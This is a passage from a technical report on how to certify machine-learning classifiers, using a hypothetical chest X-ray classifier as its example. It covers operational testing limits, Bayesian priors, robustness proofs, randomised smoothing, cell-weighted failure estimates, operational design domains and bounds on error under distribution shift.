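where P(x) is the share of encounters that should fall in range x and Q(x) is the share that does. A range that should hold many encounters but holds few adds a lot to D. The altitude data scored 1.04, and the researchers treat anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure. Yet a second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". The thresholds for both are the researchers' own guidance, since EASA sets none, so an applicant could reach either verdict by choosing the measure. The target distribution was also an expert assumption and did not come from recorded flights, so a perfect match would have shown only that the data agreed with the assumption.

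In the X-ray example, the overall error rate depends on the proportion of patients with advanced emphysema. Suppose the manufacturer tests 500 ordinary images and 500 from patients with advanced emphysema, and finds error rates of 1% and 10%. That makes 55 errors in 1,000 images, or 5.5%, but the rate in use would match this only at a hospital where half the patients have advanced emphysema. Weighting the two rates by the actual share of such patients at each site gives the earlier figures of 1.45% for the hospital that supplied the data and 3.7% for the chest clinic.

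If the weights are known, a manufacturer can test rare conditions heavily and still report the failure rate in use. If the weights are guesses, the manufacturer can still use the results to find weak conditions, such as emphysema here, but the overall failure rate is also a guess. Zhao and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to very small cells of the input space.

### Failure rates too low to test

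Testing is a practical way to support a claim of 2%, but not the failure rates that aviation demands. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered life-critical software with a required failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. A probability of 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours corresponds to an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, or 1.14 million years of testing one copy. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

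Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to see whether extrapolating the fall in failure rate as programmers remove bugs could save testing time. For one program, the fitted trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

The required test time depends heavily on how many inputs the system receives per hour. A flight-control program handles ten or more a second and could fail on any of them. For a system that receives one input a day, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time for the same 10⁻⁹ target falls to 1.32 years if each test takes only a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real systems meet this condition, partly because someone has to check the answers.

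Diagnostic software has this problem. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a manufacturer needs its software to read about 3 million X-rays without an error. If a radiologist takes five minutes to check each reading, the checking takes 250,000 hours, or more than 150 years of full-time work.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar limit from a different direction. They ask what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer is that it will survive a further t hours with probability

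t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

The same difficulty arises for road vehicles because deaths per mile are rare. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that developers would have to drive autonomous vehicles hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years. If the limit is one death per 100 million miles, the zero-failure rule requires about 300 million miles without a death. Ten million miles without a death would be weak evidence, since a fleet with ten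 times the permitted death rate would have a 37% chance of the same record.

These results show that testing alone cannot prove extremely low failure rates before release, but operational testing is still useful. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for avionics.

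Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns against giving up on measurement where it is possible. Standards are unlikely to require engineers to quantify reliability, because they cannot do so for all software, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The X-ray classifier's 2% claim is well within the range that a manufacturer can test, though a claim that it almost never causes a death would not be.

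### Counting evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule ignores everything that the assessor knew before the test. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, based on earlier evidence, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it yields a direct probability of future failure. In their model, the program survives another t hours with probability

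((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a,

where the numbers a and b describe the observer's prior belief.

When a = 1, b works like a number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the program before the test. The median time to the next failure is then b + t₀ hours. With no credit, this is t₀, the same as for an observer without a prior opinion. The same idea applies to systems that process separate items, such as X-rays. If the earlier evidence counts as 100 error-free images, the manufacturer needs only 49 more to reach 149.

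For extremely reliable systems, however, nearly all of the final estimate has to come from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000. With a = 1, b has to be 999,000, so the observer must already have believed in a median of 999,000 hours, and the test raised it by only about 0.1%. An assessor who accepts the final figure is therefore mostly accepting the prior, and should ask where it came from.

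A developer's good record provides only modest support for the claim that its next product will be reliable. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, this is 6/7, or about 86%. The calculation also treats the new product as comparable with the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

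The problem is at least as serious for a learned system, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input without a readable change in the code. Zhao and colleagues find that the prior knowledge these methods require is quite hard to obtain for deep-learning classifiers.

Prior evidence is most useful when it is comparable in size with the test that remains. Suppose an earlier study tested the same version of the classifier on 150 patients with a collapsed lung, at hospitals like those that will use it, and the classifier missed none. If the assessor gives the study full credit, the manufacturer needs 149 more such patients instead of 299, which means about 15,000 fewer consecutive scans. If the manufacturer has retrained the classifier since the study, the assessor has to decide how much credit still applies, because the formula does not determine this.

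## How is robustness shown, and can it support a reliability claim?

An operational test measures how often a classifier fails on images as they arrive. It uses only one version of each image, so it does not show whether the answer would have changed if the exposure had been slightly lower or the patient had moved. Engineers have four main ways to find out. They can prove that small changes never alter the output, build a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, estimate how often random changes cause a failure, or compare results on ordinary and altered datasets.

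### Proof within a radius

For a formal proof, an engineer picks an image x and a radius ε. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where h is the trained classifier and the double bars measure the distance between two images. Verifiers often use the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel. The proof then covers every image in which no pixel has moved by more than ε, including images in which all the pixels move at once.

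The region contains too many images to run through the network one by one, so the verifier calculates, layer by layer, limits on the values that the network can produce for any image in it. If the original answer still scores highest in the worst case, the proof is complete. If the limits are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem into parts and calculates tighter limits for each. It either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time without a result. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) is a standard on such methods.

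Within its region, a proof is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence because it covers every image. But it shows only that a program's output is stable, which is also true of the program that never flags a collapsed lung. Verifiers also make mistakes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark that targets rounding errors in computer arithmetic, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

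### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers need access to the network's weights, and the computation required grows quickly with the network's size. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. An engineer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the original classifier on each copy, and takes the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original.

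Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer under the noise, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives the radius within which the smoothed answer cannot change as

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

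This radius is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a radius of 1.16 allows one pixel to flip from black to white, but not two, because flipping two gives a distance of 1.41. If the change is spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each pixel can change by only about 0.005, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary greyscale file.

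Engineers estimate the unknown probabilities by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes a common setup with 100,000 noisy copies per image. The software calculates a lower confidence bound on p₁ and uses it in the formula, with p₂ set to 1 − p₁. If the bound is not above one half, the software abstains. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image, so about one in 1,000 certified images could have a false certificate.

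The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the zero-failure rule gives a lower bound of about 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. Stronger noise (a larger σ) can extend the radius, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) finds that it also lowers accuracy. This could be a serious problem in radiology, because noise strong enough to give a useful radius could hide the edge of a collapsed lung, which may be a thin, faint line.

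### Estimating how often changes cause a failure

A manufacturer may care less about whether a harmful change exists than about how likely one is. For an image x with right answer u and a random change t, it can estimate

R(x) = probability that h(t(x)) = u.

The simplest estimate of probabilistic robustness is the share of randomly changed copies of an image that the classifier gets right. Because the score depends on the right answer, a program that never flags anything scores zero on every image of a collapsed lung.

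The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes two forms of this approach. If engineers understand a disturbance well enough to model it, they can generate test cases directly, for example by swapping neighbouring letters in a sentence, and count how many fail. Otherwise, they can search the region around an input and estimate the probability of a failure. Either way, they must set the highest acceptable failure rate or probability before the assessment. The draft describes the second form as "not sound", meaning that it can find failures but cannot guarantee that there are none.

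Plain sampling finds rare failures slowly, so researchers also use multilevel splitting, which divides the search into stages. They draw random changes, keep the tenth that bring the classifier closest to a wrong answer, generate new changes near those, and repeat. If failures appear after six stages, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and a few thousand samples may be enough.

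Dong and colleagues compared this technique with two others on single images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each collection, they tested one network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.

| Network | Radius | Estimated failure probability | Smallest harmful change an attack found |
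|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.315 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.215 |

A verifier could not prove robustness in any of the four cases. The attack and the estimate both indicate that only the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a serious problem within the radius. But no experiment could directly check a probability of 10⁻¹⁹. That figure depends on the assumption that all changes within the radius are equally likely, and someone who wants to fool the network would not choose changes at random.

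### Performance drop and thresholds

Performance drop is the easiest of the four to apply to a change such as a new scanner, because it requires only data from both conditions, not a mathematical description of how they differ. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes between comparing pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition of interest and comparing two separate datasets that differ mainly in that condition. A manufacturer can make pairs to test for blur by blurring its own images. To get pairs for a new scanner, it would have to X-ray the same patients twice, which exposes them to extra radiation. It will more likely compare patients at one hospital with patients at another, so the drop will also reflect differences between the patients.

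The draft's pass rule compares the measured drop with the threshold and does not mention sampling error. Suppose the classifier makes 12 errors on 1,000 images from the old scanner and 30 on 1,000 from the new one. The measured drop is 1.8 percentage points, which passes a threshold of 2 points. With samples of this size, the true drop could easily be close to 3 points.

Manufacturers also have to choose the threshold themselves, based on the task, the domain and existing good practice, because the draft contains no numbers. It requires them to justify their choice, to test disturbances separately where possible as well as in meaningful combinations, and to keep checking the same thresholds on fresh data after release. It advises using the results of two of its methods only to compare networks. One of these methods is based on how far apart the categories lie, and the other on the geometry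 of the outputs. ISO now lists the document as a final draft registered for formal approval.

A manufacturer that fixes the threshold in advance cannot see a drop of 4 points and then declare 5 acceptable. The threshold may still be too lenient, so an assessor has to ask what harm the largest drop it allows would cause.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting values. Le and Cao tested how much the seed affects certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a verifier completes a proof. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars. They then ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test images for each network,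 with a limit of five minutes per image.

| Images | Radius ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so it barely reflected the differences in their robustness. The gap in robustness between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

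The comparison with those papers is imperfect because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way. Researchers who want certified robustness often train for it, and networks trained that way may vary less. A timeout also counts as a failure to certify, so some of the variation may reflect how hard a network is to analyse rather than how easily small input changes cause errors. Le and Cao tested only ten seeds and one small architecture, and they call the work preliminary.

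An approval covers one trained network, so a manufacturer could train ten and submit the best. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test results. They also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 for Mars, where the networks differed less from one another, so chance had more influence on the 50-image halves.

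The proofs for the best network remain valid for the images that the verifier checked. But the manufacturer cannot assume that the same share of other images would be certified, so it should verify the chosen network on a fresh set. It must also repeat the verification after retraining, even with the same data and settings.

### Ordinary damage to medical images

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, estimated how robust two standard networks are to image changes that might occur in a real laboratory. They used PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 small images of bowel tissue in nine classes, and kept 7,180 for testing. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.68% of the unaltered test images correctly, and the larger, ResNet-50, did better. The table gives the probability of a correct answer after a random change of each type.

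| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Brightness raised | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Brightness lowered | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Motion blur did by far the most damage. The larger network's advantage almost disappeared under blur and reversed slightly under changes in colour saturation, so higher accuracy on clean images did not ensure greater robustness.

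These figures do not measure how often the system would fail in use. The paper does not report how strong the blur was or how often laboratories produce images that blurred. If a pathologist would reject such an image and ask for another, the 40% figure matters little. If laboratories routinely send out images with milder blur, the relevant figure is between 40% and 91%, and the manufacturer would have to measure it.

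### Why a small radius does not reach a new scanner

Suppose a new scanner makes every X-ray 5% brighter, adding 0.05 to each pixel. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the L2 distance between the old and new versions is 0.05 × 224 = 11.2, nearly ten times the radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example. A radiologist might barely notice the change, but the new image is outside the region the certificate covers. The classifier may still classify it correctly, but the certificate gives no grounds for expecting that.

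A real scanner would probably also change sharpness, contrast and noise. If engineers can describe these effects mathematically, they can test them directly by blurring and brightening the existing images by realistic amounts. The results would be more relevant evidence than a proof about tiny arbitrary changes to each pixel.

A new patient group is harder still, because there is no original image to change. An X-ray of a patient with advanced emphysema differs from one of someone with healthy lungs at almost every pixel, because the anatomy is different. A robustness proof for 100 tested patients covers only tiny changes to their 100 images, and the next patient's image will almost certainly differ from each of them by more than that. The manufacturer needs images from the new group, and usually gets them from tests at new hospitals.

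Proofs about small changes are still useful against sensor noise and deliberate manipulation, where the altered image really does stay close to the original.

### From robustness to a failure rate

Robustness results describe what happens near particular inputs, while a reliability claim concerns all the inputs that a system will receive. Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two, and Dong and colleagues extended it. The method has four steps:

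1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells.
2. Estimate the probability wᵢ that the next input falls in cell i. These weights come from the operational profile.
3. Estimate the misclassification rate λᵢ inside each cell by testing many slightly different inputs.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

The estimated failure probability per input is therefore

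λ = Σ wᵢ · λᵢ.

If three cells have weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and misclassification rates 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20, the overall misclassification rate is 0.007 + 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.022, or 2.2%. The third cell receives only 5% of inputs but contributes almost half of the failures. To bring the overall rate below 2%, the manufacturer could reduce that cell's rate from 20% to below 16%. If the third cell received 10% of inputs, with the extra share coming from the first cell, the overall rate would rise to 3.15% at the original rates.

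Unlike an ordinary test, this method also tests many slightly different versions of each labelled image, so it can detect a classifier that gets the original images right but fails on those versions. The manufacturer doesn't have to pay radiologists to label them, as long as the right answer stays the same throughout the cell around each image.

### Cell size and labels

Whether the answer stays the same depends on the size of the cell. Dong and colleagues assume that images with different right answers are always at least a distance 2r apart. If the cells are smaller than r, all images in a cell have the same right answer. The assumption has some support, since earlier researchers found that in the image collections they studied, r was three to seven times the radius robustness studies normally use.

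Dong and colleagues estimate r from the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled inputs in the existing data. This distance can only shrink as more data are added, so a small dataset tends to give cells that are too large. Radiology could be a difficult case because two X-rays of the same patient, taken just before and just after a slight collapse of the lung, might differ only along a thin line.

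If all the labelled data in a cell have the same label, the method applies that label to the whole cell. If the labels conflict, it makes the cautious assumption that the classifier is always wrong there. If the cell contains no data, the method samples points from it and takes the classifier's majority answer as the true label.

This last rule is the weakest part of the method. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its predictions there may all match, and the estimated error is then zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption where such "failure regions" exist, and suggest that people may have to label them. After the scanner software update, every new X-ray could fall into cells like these.

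Dong and colleagues suggest that a formal proof used in place of sampling be credited with the share of the cell it covers. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a proof that reaches 99% of the way from the centre of a cell to its sides covers only 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the cell's volume, or about 0.04%. If the rest counts as failure, the proof has almost no effect on the estimate.

### What the case studies found

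Dong and colleagues first applied the method to points in a square. In the main example, r was about 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They estimated the weights with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill over each data point and adds up the hills. Two further datasets had sparser and denser points.

| Dataset | Error on test set | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate with profile weights |
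|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the profile weights raised the estimate because errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common. Dong and colleagues take the low estimates as a sign that the networks are robust, but there is a less favourable reading. If the test set represents actual use, its error rate already estimates λ, so a result ten times lower for the sparse points needs an explanation. An unrepresentative test set could explain part of the gap. The rule for empty cells also lowers the estimate, and sparse data leave more cells empty.

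The confidence bounds also call for caution. For the main example, Dong and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This matches their formula only if the figure they list as the variance is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the formula gives a bound of about 0.9%. The formula also assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, an assumption they admit is hard to justify.

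Results on images varied much more. The table compares the estimates from the two versions of the method.

| Network | Error on test set | Zhao and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | not tested | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | not tested | 9.7% |

For the ordinary MNIST network, the two estimates differ by a factor of 77, although the reported training and test errors are identical. The versions choose and weight the regions differently, so these choices evidently change the estimate too much for most certification claims.

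In the CIFAR-10 rows, the ordinary network makes about half as many test-set errors as the adversarially trained one, but its estimated failure rate is more than three times as high. The method assumes that real inputs are spread evenly within each region. If images in use are as clean as the test images, this assumption overstates the noise, and the ordinary network is probably more reliable.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on three applications. In one, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and adversarial training reduced the estimated failure rate. In another, a real ground robot had to recognise five traffic signs, and the same training lowered average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 0.99 to 0.80. For the one-way sign, it fell to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training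 can harm reliability if it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

The third application was CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. It uses only 11 inputs, so the researchers could check the method against 100,000 plain random samples, and the estimates agreed. This agreement supports the calculation more than its assumptions, because random sampling around existing records does not show which patients will arrive next.

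### Estimating the profile in high dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input. Splitting the brightness range of each MNIST pixel in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. No dataset could show how often inputs fall in each cell, and nearly all the cells would contain meaningless patterns.

Both teams therefore used a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the profile from those. This makes the problem manageable, but the compression can discard details. When Dong and colleagues rebuilt images of underwater scenes from the compressed version, the main objects remained but the background was blurred. On a chest X-ray, the blurred part could include the edge of the lung.

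Testing every cell is also impossible. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most common cells until they account for, say, 99% of expected inputs, and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. The untested 1% then adds one percentage point to the estimate, half of the X-ray classifier's 2% allowance. Assuming average performance in the untested cells would avoid this increase, but average performance is least likely in rare cases such as the implant. Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of regions around existing images, which gives no weight to kinds of image missing from the data.

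One advantage of the method is that the profile does not require labels. A manufacturer could collect thousands of ordinary X-rays from hospitals without asking a radiologist to read them, and could update the weights as patients or equipment change.

A manufacturer can also estimate overall error without using cells, by weighting the error rates for a few broad conditions by how often each occurs, as in the emphysema example. With ResNet-18's results, a laboratory's overall error rate would be about 10.3% if 2% of its images had motion blur and the rest were clean, and about 19.4% if 20% did. Someone still has to check that the artificial blur in the test resembles the real blur.

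## What does testing across the domain say about out-of-distribution inputs?

Testing across the approved domain shows how a classifier performs on the inputs that testers found there. Whether it also provides any evidence about an out-of-distribution (OOD) input depends on the two boundaries introduced earlier: the written description of the operational design domain (ODD), and the training data, which determine what is familiar to the model. For the hypothetical X-ray classifier, these boundaries divide inputs into four kinds.

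| | Familiar: probable under the training distribution | Unfamiliar: improbable under the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Upright adult, on a scanner make that supplied training images | Upright adult, on the same scanner after a software update |
| Outside the ODD | Child, because the training archive contained children's X-rays | Foot |

The ordinary adult X-ray poses no special problem, since any sensible test includes many like it. The certificate does not cover the X-rays of the child or the foot, although a safe product should refuse both. The X-ray taken after the software update is the hard case, because the certificate covers it but the training data give little reason to expect good performance on it.

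Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, classify inputs in a similar way for a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it. They also classify as OOD the signs that the model failed to learn because developers tuned its training for the highest overall score. These signs are familiar relative to the training distribution, though, so the failures are ordinary errors that a test set containing the signs will reveal.

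*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also distinguishes "in-ODD" from "in-distribution" inputs, and makes the surrounding system responsible for passing the model only inputs that are both. That would keep inputs that are in the ODD but out of distribution away from the model, but only if the system can recognise them.

### What a written description leaves out

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the ODD boundaries for a whole system do not always match the data boundaries that matter to its learned parts. The two differ partly because people and networks represent the world differently.

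*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a short position paper by Ryan and McDermid, centres on this point. Engineers describe a car's domain in terms of road layouts, weather and other road users, but a network receives arrays of numbers. Fog is hard for human drivers but need not be hard for the network, which may fail on something no driver would notice. One of their examples is an image recogniser that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

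Ryan and McDermid argue that a tighter description and more tests will "at best" close a few more gaps, and may create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained model to find its actual domain, then design safeguards around the gaps. They offer no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible this is.

Their objection is stronger against coverage testing than against operational testing. People choose the conditions for a coverage test, so it misses any they overlook. An operational test uses images as the hospital produces them. If the classifier fails on a texture that nobody has named, the failures will appear in the sample about as often as they do in use. The tester doesn't need to understand the cause, but the texture must already exist at the time of the test and be common enough to appear in the sample.

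Aviation engineers have defined terms for the ways a domain description and the data can disagree. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues illustrate these terms in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* with a model that operates during take-off. Its domain parameters are altitude, from sea level to 15,000 feet, and airspeed, from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4.

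| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner of the domain that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of extremes that should not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
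| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | A data error makes the input look as if it is inside | The same outlier, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside as described, but a missing parameter would have excluded it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in unusually warm air |

This kind of novelty causes certifiers the most trouble. The description omits air temperature, so the warm-air point looks ordinary, and the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225. Likewise, the X-ray classifier's description names the make of scanner but not its software version, so images taken after the update satisfy every written condition.

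Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty during operation, because if engineers had known which feature to measure, they would have included it in the domain description. An absurd output sometimes reveals the problem, but otherwise engineers rely on a thorough search for parameters during development. An inlier, an erroneous input that falls inside the domain, is nearly as hard to detect. For example, if a clerk enters a 40-month-old child's age as 40 years, the child appears to be inside the X-ray classifier's domain.

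### The case for relying on domain testing

A manufacturer that wants to dispense with OOD evidence can argue from the failure bound, which depends on how testers drew the sample and how many errors they found, not on the training distribution. An input that is unfamiliar to the model therefore still counts fully in the test.

Suppose all the training images came from two makes of scanner, but 20% of images in use come from a third. A random sample of 1,000 images from use would contain about 200 from the third make. If the classifier is wrong on 15% of those, they alone produce about 30 errors, far above the 12 that the 2% claim allows at this sample size. The classifier would fail the test without anyone having to label those images as OOD. If it passes, the result includes its performance on the third make.

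Sampling test inputs from actual use also includes rarer inputs in the right proportions. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that a statistical claim about a learned system requires these proportions for both critical and normal situations. In his example, two testers report accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same cat-and-dog classifier because they use different proportions of the two animals. Its accuracy in actual use is 90.7%. A test set can therefore mislead if its inputs are deliberately unusual or deliberately easy.

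A manufacturer can point out that the certificate makes no claim about inputs outside the domain. A demand for evidence about all such inputs would also have no clear stopping point. Restricting the claim is honest, and other industries do the same when they specify a temperature range or a maximum load.

This argument is sound if the test sample comes from the same distribution as later use and the certificate concerns only the overall failure rate. A separate OOD test would then add nothing to the proof of that rate.

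### Where that case fails

Both of those conditions are hard to satisfy. According to the National Academies, learning theory built on a single unchanging distribution breaks down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". A sample collected in March represents only the images produced at that time. If hospitals that produce a fifth of the images install the scanner update in June, and it raises the error rate there from 2% to 10%, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The certificate is then wrong, even though the March result was correct.

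Changes can also come from inside the equipment, without a new kind of patient or a new place of use. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred images from a faulty camera, and software that expects a temperature in Celsius but receives it in Fahrenheit. Testers can plan for faults like these if they think of them, but the National Academies point out that it is hard to anticipate how novelty will enter the domain.

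Manufacturers can also misjudge the conditions of use from the start. In the take-off example, the specification covers speeds only up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed that speed on take-off. According to Kaakai and colleagues, either the manufacturer meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or a requirement was missing and operators will discover it in service. No sample of passenger flights, however large, would reveal the omission.

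Even if the manual limits use to adults, a hospital's software may forward a child's X-ray unless something enforces that limit. If the classifier then confidently reports "no collapsed lung", the child may come to harm even though the certificate remains true. The manufacturer's argument that the certificate covers only adults therefore satisfies an assessor only if there is another safeguard for patients outside that group.

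Even with perfect sampling and no change in use, an overall failure rate can hide errors on rare cases, as with the implant, and some of these errors may have severe consequences. Suppose a condition affects one patient in 10,000 and a wrong answer is usually fatal. By the zero-failure rule, testers need about 30,000 random images for a 95% chance of including even one such patient. Hospitals that take two million X-rays a year will see about 200. If most other errors only make a radiologist look again, the overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm the product does.

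So the case for substitution holds for inputs that already occur in noticeable numbers, but fails for inputs that appear later, occur even though the rules prohibit them, or are both rare and dangerous. How much those inputs could change the failure rate is partly a mathematical question.

### What a test result guarantees after a shift

Let P be the distribution of the tested inputs, Q the distribution in later use, and A the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The error rate is the probability that an input falls in A, which is P(A) in the test and Q(A) in use. Mohri points out in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* that the change in the error rate is therefore exactly the change in the probability of A.

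Nobody knows the whole of A, so the cautious approach is to assume the worst. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs:

TV = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|.

The change in the probability of A cannot exceed this maximum. With E for the error rate,

E(Q) ≤ E(P) + TV.

A limit on how much more common any input can become leads to another bound. Let w be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), known as the density ratio. With e(x) marking errors as before,

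E(Q) = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · e(x) ≤ w · E(P).

If no kind of input becomes more than 1.5 times as common, an error rate of 2% can rise to at most 3%.

Both bounds assume that the right answer for each input stays the same. If radiologists changed their definition of a collapsed lung, the classifier could become wrong on images it used to get right. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a version of the total variation bound that also depends on the distance between the two sets of correct answers.

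The earlier emphysema example shows how loose these guarantees can be. The classifier's error rate was 1.45% at a hospital where 5% of patients had advanced emphysema, and 3.7% at a chest clinic where 30% did. If the images within each group are alike at both sites, the total variation distance is 0.25 and the largest density ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6.

| | Error rate at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Actual | 3.7% |
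| Density-ratio bound (6 × 1.45%) | At most 8.7% |
| Total variation bound (1.45% + 25%) | At most 26.45% |

The total variation bound is so high because it allows for the classifier being wrong on every one of the additional emphysema patients. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it lets the errors fall on any set of inputs, whereas a real classifier can make only certain patterns of errors.

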